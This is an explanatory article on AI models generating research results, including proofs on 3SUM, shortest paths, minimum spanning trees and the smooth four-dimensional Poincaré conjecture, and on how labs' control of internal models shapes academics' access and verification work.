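In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for decades. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and most experts assumed that no method could lower the exponent. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which was thought to need an exponent of 3. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

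For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, so nobody will use the method to save time. The result matters because researchers had shown that many other problems were hard by assuming that these two were. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams, professors at Columbia and MIT, simplified and strengthened it. But they could start only once somebody at Anthropic showed them the proof, and Anthropic could have shown it to other people or waited.

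In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved an old problem about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Their method runs in time proportional to the size of the network, as other researchers' 1995 method did, but without relying on random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released to the public that month. The academics' part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

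This is the best evidence for the optimists. Three academics used a public model to settle a question that had been open for decades, and they didn't need a company's permission. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says using AI this way has become standard. The academics still needed expertise to choose the problem and recognise a correct answer. We don't know how much they spent on the model, or how many other academics tried equally hard problems and failed.

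In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in topology, the study of shapes. It did so by constructing "exotic" spheres, four-dimensional spaces that you can match to an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI published six papers, with the main result proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians outside OpenAI can check that result on an ordinary computer, but they can't use the model to work on other conjectures.

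Labs with powerful internal models can also give academics a lot of results to check. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians may spend more time on a company's results and less on their own questions. Some will think this is worthwhile, since they get to work on important theorems early.

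OpenAI's internal model did something extraordinary with the exotic spheres, but a public model might have been able to do it too. The public model GPT-6.2 Astra came out before the December papers, so mathematicians could still give it the same conjecture, with web access turned off, and see how far it gets. If it succeeded, that would mean academics had needed only the money and the idea of trying. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have run its own model for far longer than a university could afford.
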